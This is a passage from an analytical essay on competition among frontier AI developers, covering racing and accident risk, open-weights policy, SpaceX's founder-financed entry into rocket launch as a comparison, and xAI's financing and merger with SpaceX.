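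Competition mainly protects people who can switch developers. A customer can leave a developer that charges too much or gives slanted answers, but people can't opt out of a disaster caused by a company, even if they never bought from it. Suppose a lone laboratory has a 10% chance of seizing power and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. With five laboratories, each carrying its own 2% risk, the chance of an accident is almost 10%. Competition would then have to cut the chance of a power grab to below about 2.4% to make the world safer overall. If each laboratory's chance of an accident were only 0.5%, cutting the chance of a power grab to just below 8.2% would be enough. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely people think an accident is, and whether they think racing makes one more likely.

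Rivals that restrain one another now may also stop doing so later. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and paid expert for Musk's side, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing lead. He called the "winner take all" struggle itself a threat to humanity, ABC News reported.

The argument supports having more than one developer much more strongly than it supports adding an eighth. Two or three independent suppliers would be enough for a government to avoid relying on one. Davidson and colleagues also recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the best systems, all of which can work with few developers. But the suppliers must be independent, and Anthropic rents compute from several of its rivals.

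### Founding a safer laboratory

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that hoped to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It said it would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents. Its funders committed $1 billion. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) quotes the original announcement, which called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

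In a January 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should keep other developers honest by "leading by example" and should not risk destroying the world to win a race. He also proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growth to 900 staff by the end of 2020. Six months earlier, Sutskever had written that building safe AGI required the best results every year and an overwhelming hardware advantage. The founders thought they had to be near the front of the field to shape how AI developed, and staying there would cost billions of dollars. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise the money.

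Several people who had led the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 later founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-minded company should build frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or retrain it also need the model itself, not just rented access to it. Anthropic acknowledged that its work could speed up a dangerous technology, but thought that staying far behind the frontier would slow vital research.

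Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and launched xAI that July. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it realistic, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He therefore saw a choice between being a spectator and a participant, as Hawley reported in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*. "Competition makes companies honest," he told listeners. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) quotes Kyle Kosic, an xAI employee who came from OpenAI, who thought the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

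Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company promises to work on a single product, free from short-term commercial pressure, and to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Even without commercial pressure, a laboratory still has a reason to hurry, because a faster rival could build superintelligence first.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The company objected that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train frontier systems, and it promised to share code, datasets and methods for building safe AI.

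Founders or former employees of OpenAI started all four later companies. Each could reasonably think that the race would happen anyway and that one more laboratory would barely change its speed. But together they turned OpenAI's contest with Google into a much larger one.

In Gan's calibration, even a third laboratory that nearly halts its capability research raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 57%, because the other two race harder than they would as a pair. In the model, every laboratory devotes the same share of compute to safety, so a real newcomer might still offset the added risk with better safety research or by changing how its rivals behave. In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's case on this point unpersuasive because it did not discuss the strong incentives that founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate, or explain why other laboratories would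 pay attention to the company's safety work.

### Whether safety practices spread

Written safety policies are the clearest example of a practice moving from a newcomer to older companies. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain capability level unless it could meet safety standards, and it published such a policy in September. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy is much easier than keeping to it when a rival is about to release a better model.

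Restraint in releasing models spread less well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic had begun to release Claude by the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is a weak test of leading by example, since an unreleased model gives rivals little to follow.

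Safety-minded rivals also did not stop OpenAI from changing its stated purpose. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version cut the mission to a single sentence that did not mention safety. The change shows how easily a founding promise can lapse, though what a company tests and publishes is a better measure of its conduct. Musk sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying their shared vision. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, a federal judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against him and dismissed his claims, by which time OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

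Researchers who move between companies could spread caution, but their moves can also concentrate cautious people in one company. For example, the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic could no longer argue for caution inside OpenAI.

By 2026, concern about the pace of AI development was common in both older and newer companies. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sutskever, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Some signatories may have picked up the concern from colleagues at other laboratories, or they may all have been reacting to the same technology. They sought government help after safety-minded laboratories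 had spent eight years trying to lead by example.

### Choice and open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict models that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

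The companies argued that start-ups, universities and public bodies could build on a downloaded model and save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. Customers would control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Outside researchers could look for flaws, and defenders of computer systems would have tools comparable to the attackers'. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The companies asked for more compute for start-ups and researchers, and for policies that keep "the frontier plural".

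Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, nine days before the letter. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it asked the model to retrain itself never to use the letter "e", which instructions alone could not reliably achieve. Someone with the same access could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company concedes that people who can change a model this deeply can also make it harmful.

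Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply from Amodei. He denied ever wanting a ban and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years. Developers also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wanted the results used to determine whether open ones pose more risk.

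Closed models have failed too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed to a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The incident arose from OpenAI's tests of its own models' hacking abilities and had nothing to do with open weights.

The signatories had commercial reasons to want more developers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observed that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. The five model developers it counted among them all published weights already. Nvidia invests in model developers and sells chips to the many companies that run downloaded models. Unlike Google and Amazon, most of those companies don't design chips they could use instead. Venture funds on the list gain from having more start-ups to back. Anthropic's position also suits its business, since it sells access to closed models.

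Commercial interest explains less about the companies that signed later. The signatories of the August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which all sell closed models. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines were not among the signatories, even though Thinking Machines had just released Inkling.

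Customers can get many of these benefits even with few frontier developers, since thousands of companies can run and adapt the same published model. Open weights also give outside researchers the direct access that Anthropic's founders thought required their own company, which weakens the case for starting another laboratory to do safety research. But Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. If the worst problems appear only in the most capable systems, as Anthropic expects, researchers who rely on open models may be unable to study those problems until months after the leading developers encounter them.

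## SpaceX and founder-financed entry into rocket launch

Elon Musk entered another capital-intensive industry with his own money long before he helped found OpenAI. He started the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, after making a fortune from the payments company PayPal. SpaceX now carries more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit each year. A founder with a fortune can therefore enter an industry that looks closed, but many other companies tried the same and most failed.

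### The launch market in 2002

A new rocket company had to pay for years of engineering before it could sell a flight. The established companies were not especially efficient. A NASA history of commercial cargo flights quotes official documents from 2002 that described American commercial rockets as "based largely on decades-old technology". Under NASA's usual contracts, the government paid for delays and overruns. Advocates of private spaceflight complained that this rewarded companies for doing more work, less efficiently.

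Earlier attempts to build cheaper launch vehicles had failed. NASA cancelled two experimental reusable vehicles, the X-33 and X-34, during development. In 2002 it also dropped the Space Launch Initiative, which was meant to produce reusable rockets that private companies would own and run. A start-up, Rotary Rocket, worked on a cone-shaped craft with helicopter blades, but it never reached orbit.

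The law was more encouraging, because acts of 1990 and 1998 required NASA to buy launches and other space transport from American companies when it needed them. A newcomer that reached orbit before its money ran out would have at least one large potential customer.

### Who paid for SpaceX

Musk invested about $100 million in SpaceX. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) puts the cost of developing the company's first rocket, Falcon 1, at about $90 million, so his money covered little more than the rocket's development. Falcon 1 failed in 2006, in 2007 and in August 2008. It reached orbit on its fourth flight that September, when the company had almost run out of money.

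In August 2006, five months after SpaceX's first launch failed and before any had succeeded, NASA chose the company for a $500 million programme to develop private cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. NASA paid a fixed sum for each milestone, left the designs to the companies and expected private investors to share the cost. Another company in the programme, Rocketplane Kistler, fell behind on its financial milestones. NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler in October 2007 and gave the remaining money to a competitor, Orbital Sciences.

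The programme also provided expertise. Its office never had more than 14 civil servants, but it could call on over 100 specialists from across NASA to review the companies' work and advise on problems.

NASA wanted new suppliers because it planned to retire the Space Shuttle and didn't want to depend on Russian spacecraft. It was also losing the Delta II, a rocket it had long used for science missions. GAO's *Medium Launch Transition Strategy Leverages Ongoing Investments but Is Not Without Risk* (2010) warned that the Delta II was out of production and that NASA had certified no other rocket of similar cost and performance.

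| Date | Source of money | Amount | SpaceX's record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2002 | Musk | about $100m | No flights at first |
| August 2006 | NASA development agreement | $278m, later $396m | One failure |
| August 2008 | Founders Fund, a venture firm | $20m | Three failures |
| December 2008 | NASA contract for 12 cargo flights | $1.6bn | One success |
| January 2015 | Google and Fidelity | $1bn | Regular cargo deliveries |
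| 2026 | Stock-market investors | $86bn | Most of the world's mass to orbit |

SpaceX had spent less than $800 million in total by early 2011, and Musk had contributed about an eighth of that. His money mattered most at the beginning, when few others would have funded the company. NASA's contracts then probably saved SpaceX, since a company with one successful flight would have struggled to win $1.6 billion of business from anyone else. If the fourth flight had failed too, Musk's money might not have been enough to keep the company going.

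The final row of the table covers the whole company that went public, which included the rocket business, the Starlink satellite internet service and Musk's AI company xAI, which it had bought that February. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that Musk would keep about 82% of the votes after the share sale. He therefore kept control even though others had supplied nearly all of the company's money.

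### What NASA thought Falcon 9 should have cost

SpaceX's second rocket, Falcon 9, is much larger than Falcon 1 and handles most of the company's launch business today. The company says it took four and a half years and just over $300 million to get from a blank sheet to the first launch. NASA compared that cost with an estimate from its own model, which predicts a rocket's cost from the weight of its parts and how the project is run. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two rounds of results.

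| Estimate | Assumed way of working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2010 | Traditional NASA project | $3,977m |
| First, 2010 | More commercial approach | about $1,700m |
| Revised, 2011 | Government pays costs plus a fee | $1,383m |
| Revised, 2011 | Fixed price, no government oversight | $443m |
| SpaceX's own figure | | just over $300m |

NASA's first estimate for Falcon 9 was about thirteen times what SpaceX said it had spent, but much of the gap came from poor inputs. NASA staff visited the company and learned that Falcon 9 reused more of Falcon 1 than they had assumed, and that they had counted some structural weight as electronics, which cost more per pound. These corrections cut the traditional estimate by almost two thirds, even though the new version included two test rockets instead of one.

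The two revised estimates are also less comparable than they look, because the fixed-price version leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems. These omissions account for about half of the $939 million difference. The rest reflects assumptions about how SpaceX works, including stable requirements and fewer managers. Without the two test rockets, the fixed-price estimate for development is $300 million, almost exactly SpaceX's figure. This match is weak evidence for the model because NASA chose the new inputs after talking to the company.

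NASA did no detailed analysis of why its predictions differed from SpaceX's costs. SpaceX attributed the difference to its small workforce, limited infrastructure and practice of making parts itself. It estimated that subcontracting a dollar of work cost between $3 and $5 because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit.

An estimate based on how established companies built rockets would have put the cost of entry several times too high. But $300 million is too low, because it leaves out Falcon 1, on which SpaceX learned to build rockets. The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 similarly leaves out earlier work. Musk explained in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* that the $800 million total also covered launch sites, a factory and the Dragon cargo capsule. A company hoping to repeat what SpaceX had done by 2011 should have budgeted $800 million.

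### Blue Origin's quarter of a century

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started Blue Origin in 2000 with far more to spend than Musk had. Webull's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin Raised $10 Billion at a $130 Billion Valuation* reports that he sold roughly $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it. At that rate, Blue Origin spent more in one year than SpaceX had in its first nine years. Yet its large rocket, New Glenn, first reached orbit in January 2025, 24 years after the company was founded, while SpaceX took six years to get a rocket to orbit.

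The comparison is a little unfair to Blue Origin, which also built a rocket for space tourists and engines for another launch company, and whose New Glenn is far bigger than Falcon 1. Still, Blue Origin may have faced less pressure than SpaceX, because Bezos's wealth let it miss its targets for years without running out of money.

Blue Origin stayed in the market for 25 years because its owner wanted it to, which complicates the view that high costs leave room for only a few firms. An AI laboratory with an equally rich and determined backer could also keep competing long after doing so stopped making financial sense.

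Even Bezos eventually sought outside investors for Blue Origin. Popa (2026), in *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last*, attributed the change to a space race that had outgrown his wealth. In December 2026, Blue Origin announced that it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation above $140 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI took part, according to *Inside the $10B funding round for Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin* (Revell, 2026). Four days earlier, Amazon had ordered 120 more New Glenn launches starting in 2029, according to *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (GeekRadar, 2026). Blue Origin could thus sell launches to another company Bezos had founded, while SpaceX's crucial customer had been NASA.

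### More than 200 small rockets

SpaceX's success encouraged many imitators, most of which planned rockets closer in size to Falcon 1. Kulu's survey lists 216 small rockets as of August 2025, including some older and state-backed ones. Company foundings peaked between 2016 and 2020.

By 2025 developers had cancelled 71 of these 216 rockets and retired 20 after at least one launch attempt. Another 21 projects had gone quiet. Of the rest, 67 were in development, 20 were little more than ideas and 17 were operational. Only 37 rockets had attempted to reach orbit, and at most 32, or 15% of the total, had reached it. Some projects still in development may raise that share.

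Money was necessary but far from sufficient. Nearly every company with a working rocket had raised at least $100 million, and so had several that failed:

- Virgin Orbit, part of Richard Branson's Virgin group, launched its rocket from under the wing of an airliner and reached orbit several times. It had forecast $766 million of launch revenue for 2024 but went bankrupt in 2023.
- Astra reached orbit in 2021, the year it joined the stock market at a value of about $2.1 billion. It left in 2024 at a price of about $10 million.
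- Relativity Space raised more than $1.3 billion and abandoned its first rocket after a single flight in 2023.
- ABL Space Systems raised roughly $500 million, lost its first rocket in a failed launch in 2023 and turned to missiles the next year.

Some of the forecasts behind these investments were far too optimistic. Astra told investors in 2021 that it would launch 300 rockets in 2025, which is more than the 263 orbital launch attempts made worldwide in 2024.

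The surviving companies also had to compete with SpaceX, which sells spare room on Falcon 9 to owners of small satellites for about $6,500 per kilogram. The price is roughly $37,500 per kilogram on Rocket Lab's Electron, the most successful of the small rockets. SpaceX carried about 800 payloads this way in three years, many of which small-launch companies had once expected to fly. Customers who want a particular orbit or date may still pay for a dedicated launch. But SpaceX, the leader, priced its less convenient service low enough to take much of the market, as Shaked and Sutton's theory of quality competition would suggest.

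Kulu estimates very roughly that investors have put $7 billion to $8 billion into small launch since 2002, and expects that most companies will never earn back what was invested in them. Only Rocket Lab had reached an early form of profit. In the first half of 2025, it took in $7.5 million per launch and spent $5.3 million, excluding the cost of developing new rockets.

SpaceX's stock-market value passed $1 trillion in 2026, more than a hundred times that investment. Someone who had backed every launch company from the start, including SpaceX, would have done very well. Most investors in small-launch companies invested too late to earn that return. Launch services also brought in only about a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

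### How one entrant came to dominate

Payload's *The State of Launch 2025* (2025) credits SpaceX with 95% of the 145 US launches in 2024, or about 138 flights. That was slightly more than half of the world's launch attempts that year. SpaceX's share of mass was larger, at 80%, because Falcon 9 carries heavy loads. Many of those loads were SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so the 80% figure overstates its share of the business that other launch companies could have won.

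SpaceX's position with the US government is even stronger. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme and all five American flights to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

SpaceX was the first company to land and reuse the booster of an orbital rocket, which greatly reduced its costs. It has since spent much of what it earns trying to widen its lead. Its Space segment, which covers launches for customers, had revenue of $4.1 billion in 2025 and spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, a much larger rocket designed to be fully reusable. The segment lost $657 million that year but would have made about $2.3 billion without the Starship spending. That spending is an endogenous sunk cost in Sutton's sense, and a rival has to match both Starship and SpaceX's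 current rocket.

The US government, which earlier helped SpaceX challenge the established launch companies, now pays to keep it from becoming the only supplier. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided 54 future missions among three companies, giving 28 to SpaceX and the rest to Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Behind the Black's *Space Force awards SpaceX and ULA seven launches* reports a later award of five launches to SpaceX for $714 million and two to ULA for $428 million. ULA's price per launch was 50% higher, though its missions may have been harder.

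### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rocket launch was much cheaper to enter than frontier AI. By early 2011, SpaceX had spent in total about as much as Anthropic spent on compute each week in the third quarter of 2026. Rockets also stay useful for longer. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and SpaceX still sells flights on it, while a frontier AI model loses much of its market share within months. A founder financing an AI company therefore soon has to pay for another model, even if the first one is good.

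Failures are also easier to see in rocketry than in AI, where a model can have a serious flaw that nobody notices until millions of people are using it. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on 28 May 2026. The blast destroyed the rocket and damaged the company's only working launch pad, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). The industry knew immediately, and shares in other space companies fell. By August the company said it had found the cause, and by late October it had rebuilt the pad's tower.

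Most of the damage from a failed launch falls on the company and its customers. SpaceX lost three rockets over the Pacific, and a fourth loss would have hurt Musk and his employees far more than anyone else. A launch company therefore has a strong reason to be careful, however many rivals it has. An AI catastrophe of the kind in the racing models, by contrast, would harm everyone. More than 200 rocket projects could waste several billion dollars, which is the harm the excess-entry theorem describes, without putting the public in much danger. The theorem is little help in judging whether 200 AI laboratories would be safe.

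An American company also needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can launch a rocket commercially. Before each demonstration mission in the cargo programme, NASA rehearsed with the FAA and federal accident investigators how it would respond to an accident. SmallSat News (2026) lists a backlog at the FAA among the industry's problems, but licensing prevents a new entrant from lowering the safety standard for everyone by rushing. The United States has no comparable licence for training an AI model.

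Rockets pose one danger that grows with the number of companies building them, because the same technology can carry a warhead. Kulu cites research that found small-rocket projects in at least eight countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to limit missile exports. Even if a company in one of those countries fails to reach orbit, its engineers may come away knowing how to build a missile.

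## xAI's route to the frontier and what it cost

xAI is the clearest case of a late entrant joining the leading AI developers. Elon Musk founded it with eleven researchers in March 2023, when OpenAI was already seven years old. By August 2024 it had reached the top three in Korinek and Vipra's ranking. In February 2026 it gave up its independence and became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

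SpaceX went public four months later, and its filings disclosed xAI's finances. The figures also include X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which xAI bought in March 2025. X earned nearly all of the two companies' revenue in 2023 and 2024, so the combined figures understate how much xAI depended on investors in those years.

### Seventeen months to the top three

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and a second version the following August. Musk's other companies helped. In December 2023 he had Nvidia redirect 12,000 of its H100 chips from Tesla, his car company, to X, which offered Grok to its subscribers. Tesla received chips from X's later orders in exchange. xAI also learned from the leader. Musk testified in 2026 that it had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok.

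| AI division, including X | Revenue | Research and development | Operating loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0bn | $0.2bn | $4.0bn | $0.5bn |
| 2024 | $2.6bn | $1.2bn | $1.6bn | $5.6bn |
| 2025 | $3.2bn | $5.1bn | $6.4bn | $12.7bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8bn | $2.4bn | $2.5bn | $7.7bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6bn | | $1.3bn | $15.8bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6bn | | | $16.4bn |

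The figures up to March 2026 come from SpaceX. Second-quarter revenue is from Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, the loss from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and capital spending from SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) covers the third quarter. Most of the 2023 loss was unrelated to AI, because X wrote off $3.8 billion when it dropped the Twitter brand.

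xAI's capital spending, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, totalled $6.1 billion in 2023 and 2024. Research costs added roughly $1 billion, excluding chip depreciation, since the capital figure already counts the chips. xAI therefore joined the leading group for about $7 billion. Over the next 21 months, the division's capital spending was $52.7 billion, though some of the later capacity serves other developers.

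The division lost about $530 million a month in 2025 and $820 million a month in early 2026. Its cash outflow was larger, because a company pays for chips when it buys them but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. The division used about $1.2 billion a month in 2025 and $2.8 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026, counting capital spending but not depreciation, share awards, one-off charges or interest on its debts.

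### Building in Memphis

xAI's main data centre, Colossus, is in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The first group of chips there came online in 122 days, according to SpaceX, and the first group at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison is generous to Colossus, which started with a building already standing, but the difference is still large.

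Getting electricity is often the slowest part of such a project. At first, xAI generated nearly all of its own with gas turbines on site, so it did not have to wait for a full connection to the grid. This also harmed people living nearby. The NAACP and other civil rights groups sued in April 2026, alleging that Colossus II was operating without the federal air permits it needed. xAI's speed therefore depended partly on how much legal risk Musk would accept, and a more cautious company with the same money might have taken longer.

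By March 2026 the two sites held chips that could draw about one gigawatt. The division had by then recorded $26.5 billion in capital spending, well below the $38 billion that Epoch AI's estimate implies for a data centre of that size. SpaceX says it built Colossus II for much less per megawatt than the industry norm, but it also leases some of its equipment, and capital spending excludes part of that cost.

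### Investors, lenders and X

In December 2024 xAI raised $6 billion from investors including BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital, bringing its total funding to more than $12 billion. Three months later it bought X by issuing new shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. xAI gained X's advertising income and several hundred million users to whom it could offer Grok, but also took on X's debt.

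The division then raised at least $16 billion from loans and similar arrangements in 2025. One set of xAI's notes paid 12.5% interest, which suggests that lenders saw a real risk of not being repaid.

Shareholders were more optimistic, and xAI raised another $20 billion in January 2026, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. The round valued the company at $230 billion, according to Fintool's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record $1.25 Trillion Mega-Merger Ahead of Blockbuster IPO* (2026).

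Twenty billion dollars would have lasted about seven months at the rate the division was using cash in early 2026, and less than four months at the second quarter's rate of capital spending. An independent xAI would have needed a record-size funding round two or three times a year to keep building at that pace.

### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, a few weeks after that round closed. xAI's investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each share they held, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's investors got a fifth of the combined company.

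Musk presented xAI's merger with SpaceX as a way to combine AI with rockets and eventually put data centres in orbit. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also investigating xAI after Grok spread sexualised images. The two explanations could both be true, but only xAI's financial trouble explains the timing, since orbital data centres were years away. The $250 billion price is weak evidence of what xAI was worth, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

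The sale immediately made borrowing cheaper. In March, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used it to repay xAI's and X's debts, including the 12.5% notes. The new loan cost between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points more than a benchmark rate for borrowing between banks and other large institutions. SpaceX had to repay the loan from the proceeds of its coming share sale, so people who bought shares in June paid off debts that Musk's AI and social media companies had built up before the merger.

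Starlink was profitable, but SpaceX's older businesses together had almost nothing left over for AI in 2025. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising the AI division, but Starlink had less to spare than this suggests. The division that runs it earned $7.2 billion before depreciation and share awards, and spent $4.2 billion on satellites and equipment. The remaining $3.0 billion was slightly less than the shortfall at the rocket division, which was developing Starship. The older businesses did give xAI collateral that lenders would accept and a company that stock-market investors wanted to own.

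AI soon became by far SpaceX's most expensive project. The company had raised just over $9 billion from shareholders since 2002 to build its rocket and satellite businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI division's capital spending exceeded that amount in less than two months.

### Renting chips to competitors

The AI division now sells computing capacity to other developers. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts this at $15 billion a year until May 2029, nearly five times the division's total revenue in 2025. Google and Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, are also customers.

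These contracts greatly increased the AI division's revenue. In the second quarter one customer, probably Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web. That was about $1.5 billion, more than half of the AI division's revenue. Live in the Future, citing Barron's, reports that Anthropic's contract was still ramping up during that quarter and Google's had not begun. The division's revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic's original contract would account for about half of that.

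Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, of which Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion. The other two divisions together made about $0.4 billion. The AI division earned that full amount if the rocket business broke even, or about $1 billion if rockets lost as much as in the second quarter. Either way, its profit was much smaller than the $16.4 billion of capital spending.

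Morningstar argues that the deal shows where the value lies, since Anthropic would be unlikely to rent these servers if Grok were a serious threat to it. This slightly overstates the case, because Anthropic was short of compute in 2026 and also rents from Google, whose models compete with its own. But a developer that expected to earn more by using those chips for its own models would be reluctant to lease so many to a rival. Morningstar calls the capacity dormant, which suggests that xAI built data centres faster than it found uses for them.

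The income is also less secure than the contract's 2029 end date suggests. The Primer Desk points out that either side can end the cloud agreements on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX cannot cancel the capital commitments behind them. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another customer for a very large number of chips, and few companies outside the AI industry need that many. EconoTimes reports that the analyst Craig Moffett also raised concerns about the need for customers beyond the technology sector.

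### What the money bought

The division acquired chips and buildings quickly. It also added staff quickly, but at considerable expense. Its share awards rose from $16 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025, and SpaceX later bought Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase, completed in August 2026, cost slightly more than the division's total capital spending from 2023 to September 2026. An independent xAI could hardly have afforded it, because its owners would have had to give up about a fifth of the company.

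About half of the eleven researchers who started xAI with Musk had left by around the time of the merger, and the last left in March 2026, three years after the company began. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink executive, became xAI's president in April. The departures suggest that shares worth a great deal on paper were not enough to keep the founders. They are not evidence of technical failure, because later models show that the company could replace the founders' skills or had already spread them among other staff.

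Revenue grew even more slowly. SpaceX's accounts, which include both xAI and X throughout, show an increase of only 22% in 2025, to slightly more than the two companies had earned in 2023. Asplund estimates that they were earning at a rate of $3.8 billion a year by the end of 2025, 38 times as much as in 2024, but the 2024 figure excludes X. Subscriptions to X and Grok together added $365 million in 2025. About 1.9 million people were paying for Grok's own subscriptions by March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier, but too few to support a frontier developer.

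xAI's models remained competitive. The company released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. In August 2026 the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, claimed that Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Hall, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Independent tests gave the claim some support. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, level with the strongest version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Cole, *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With 61 on AI Index*, 2026). It also tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of long tasks that require using software tools (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026).

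xAI's tie for first place is remarkable for a company in its fourth year, but it will not last, because frontier models lose market share within months. The company released Grok 4.7 in September, renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, and will have to keep paying for successor models.

### Which view the case supports

The ease with which xAI raised capital supports the view that there is enough for newcomers. Investors put more than $32 billion into the company, most of it before Grok earned much. After the merger with SpaceX, their fifth of the combined company was worth more than $300 billion at SpaceX's June share price. That return will probably encourage people to fund other laboratories, even though much of it came from a merger that few other founders could have arranged.

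The rest of xAI's record fits the view that cost limits the frontier to a few firms. xAI was a newcomer without much revenue and, as that view implies, it had to keep raising larger sums and joined a richer company after almost three years. Musk also had options that a laboratory founded by well-known researchers lacks. He could redirect chips from a car company, add a social network with an established income, and sell the combined company to another whose votes he controlled.

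The contract with Anthropic is the strongest reason to doubt that xAI needed SpaceX. The Memphis data centres already had about one gigawatt of chips at the end of March, and an independent xAI could presumably have rented them out on similar terms. The income might have kept the company in business, but it would not have paid for $32.3 billion of capital spending over the next two quarters, when the whole division took in $10.1 billion. Without SpaceX, xAI might have survived mainly by renting computing capacity to other developers, with a smaller research programme of its own.

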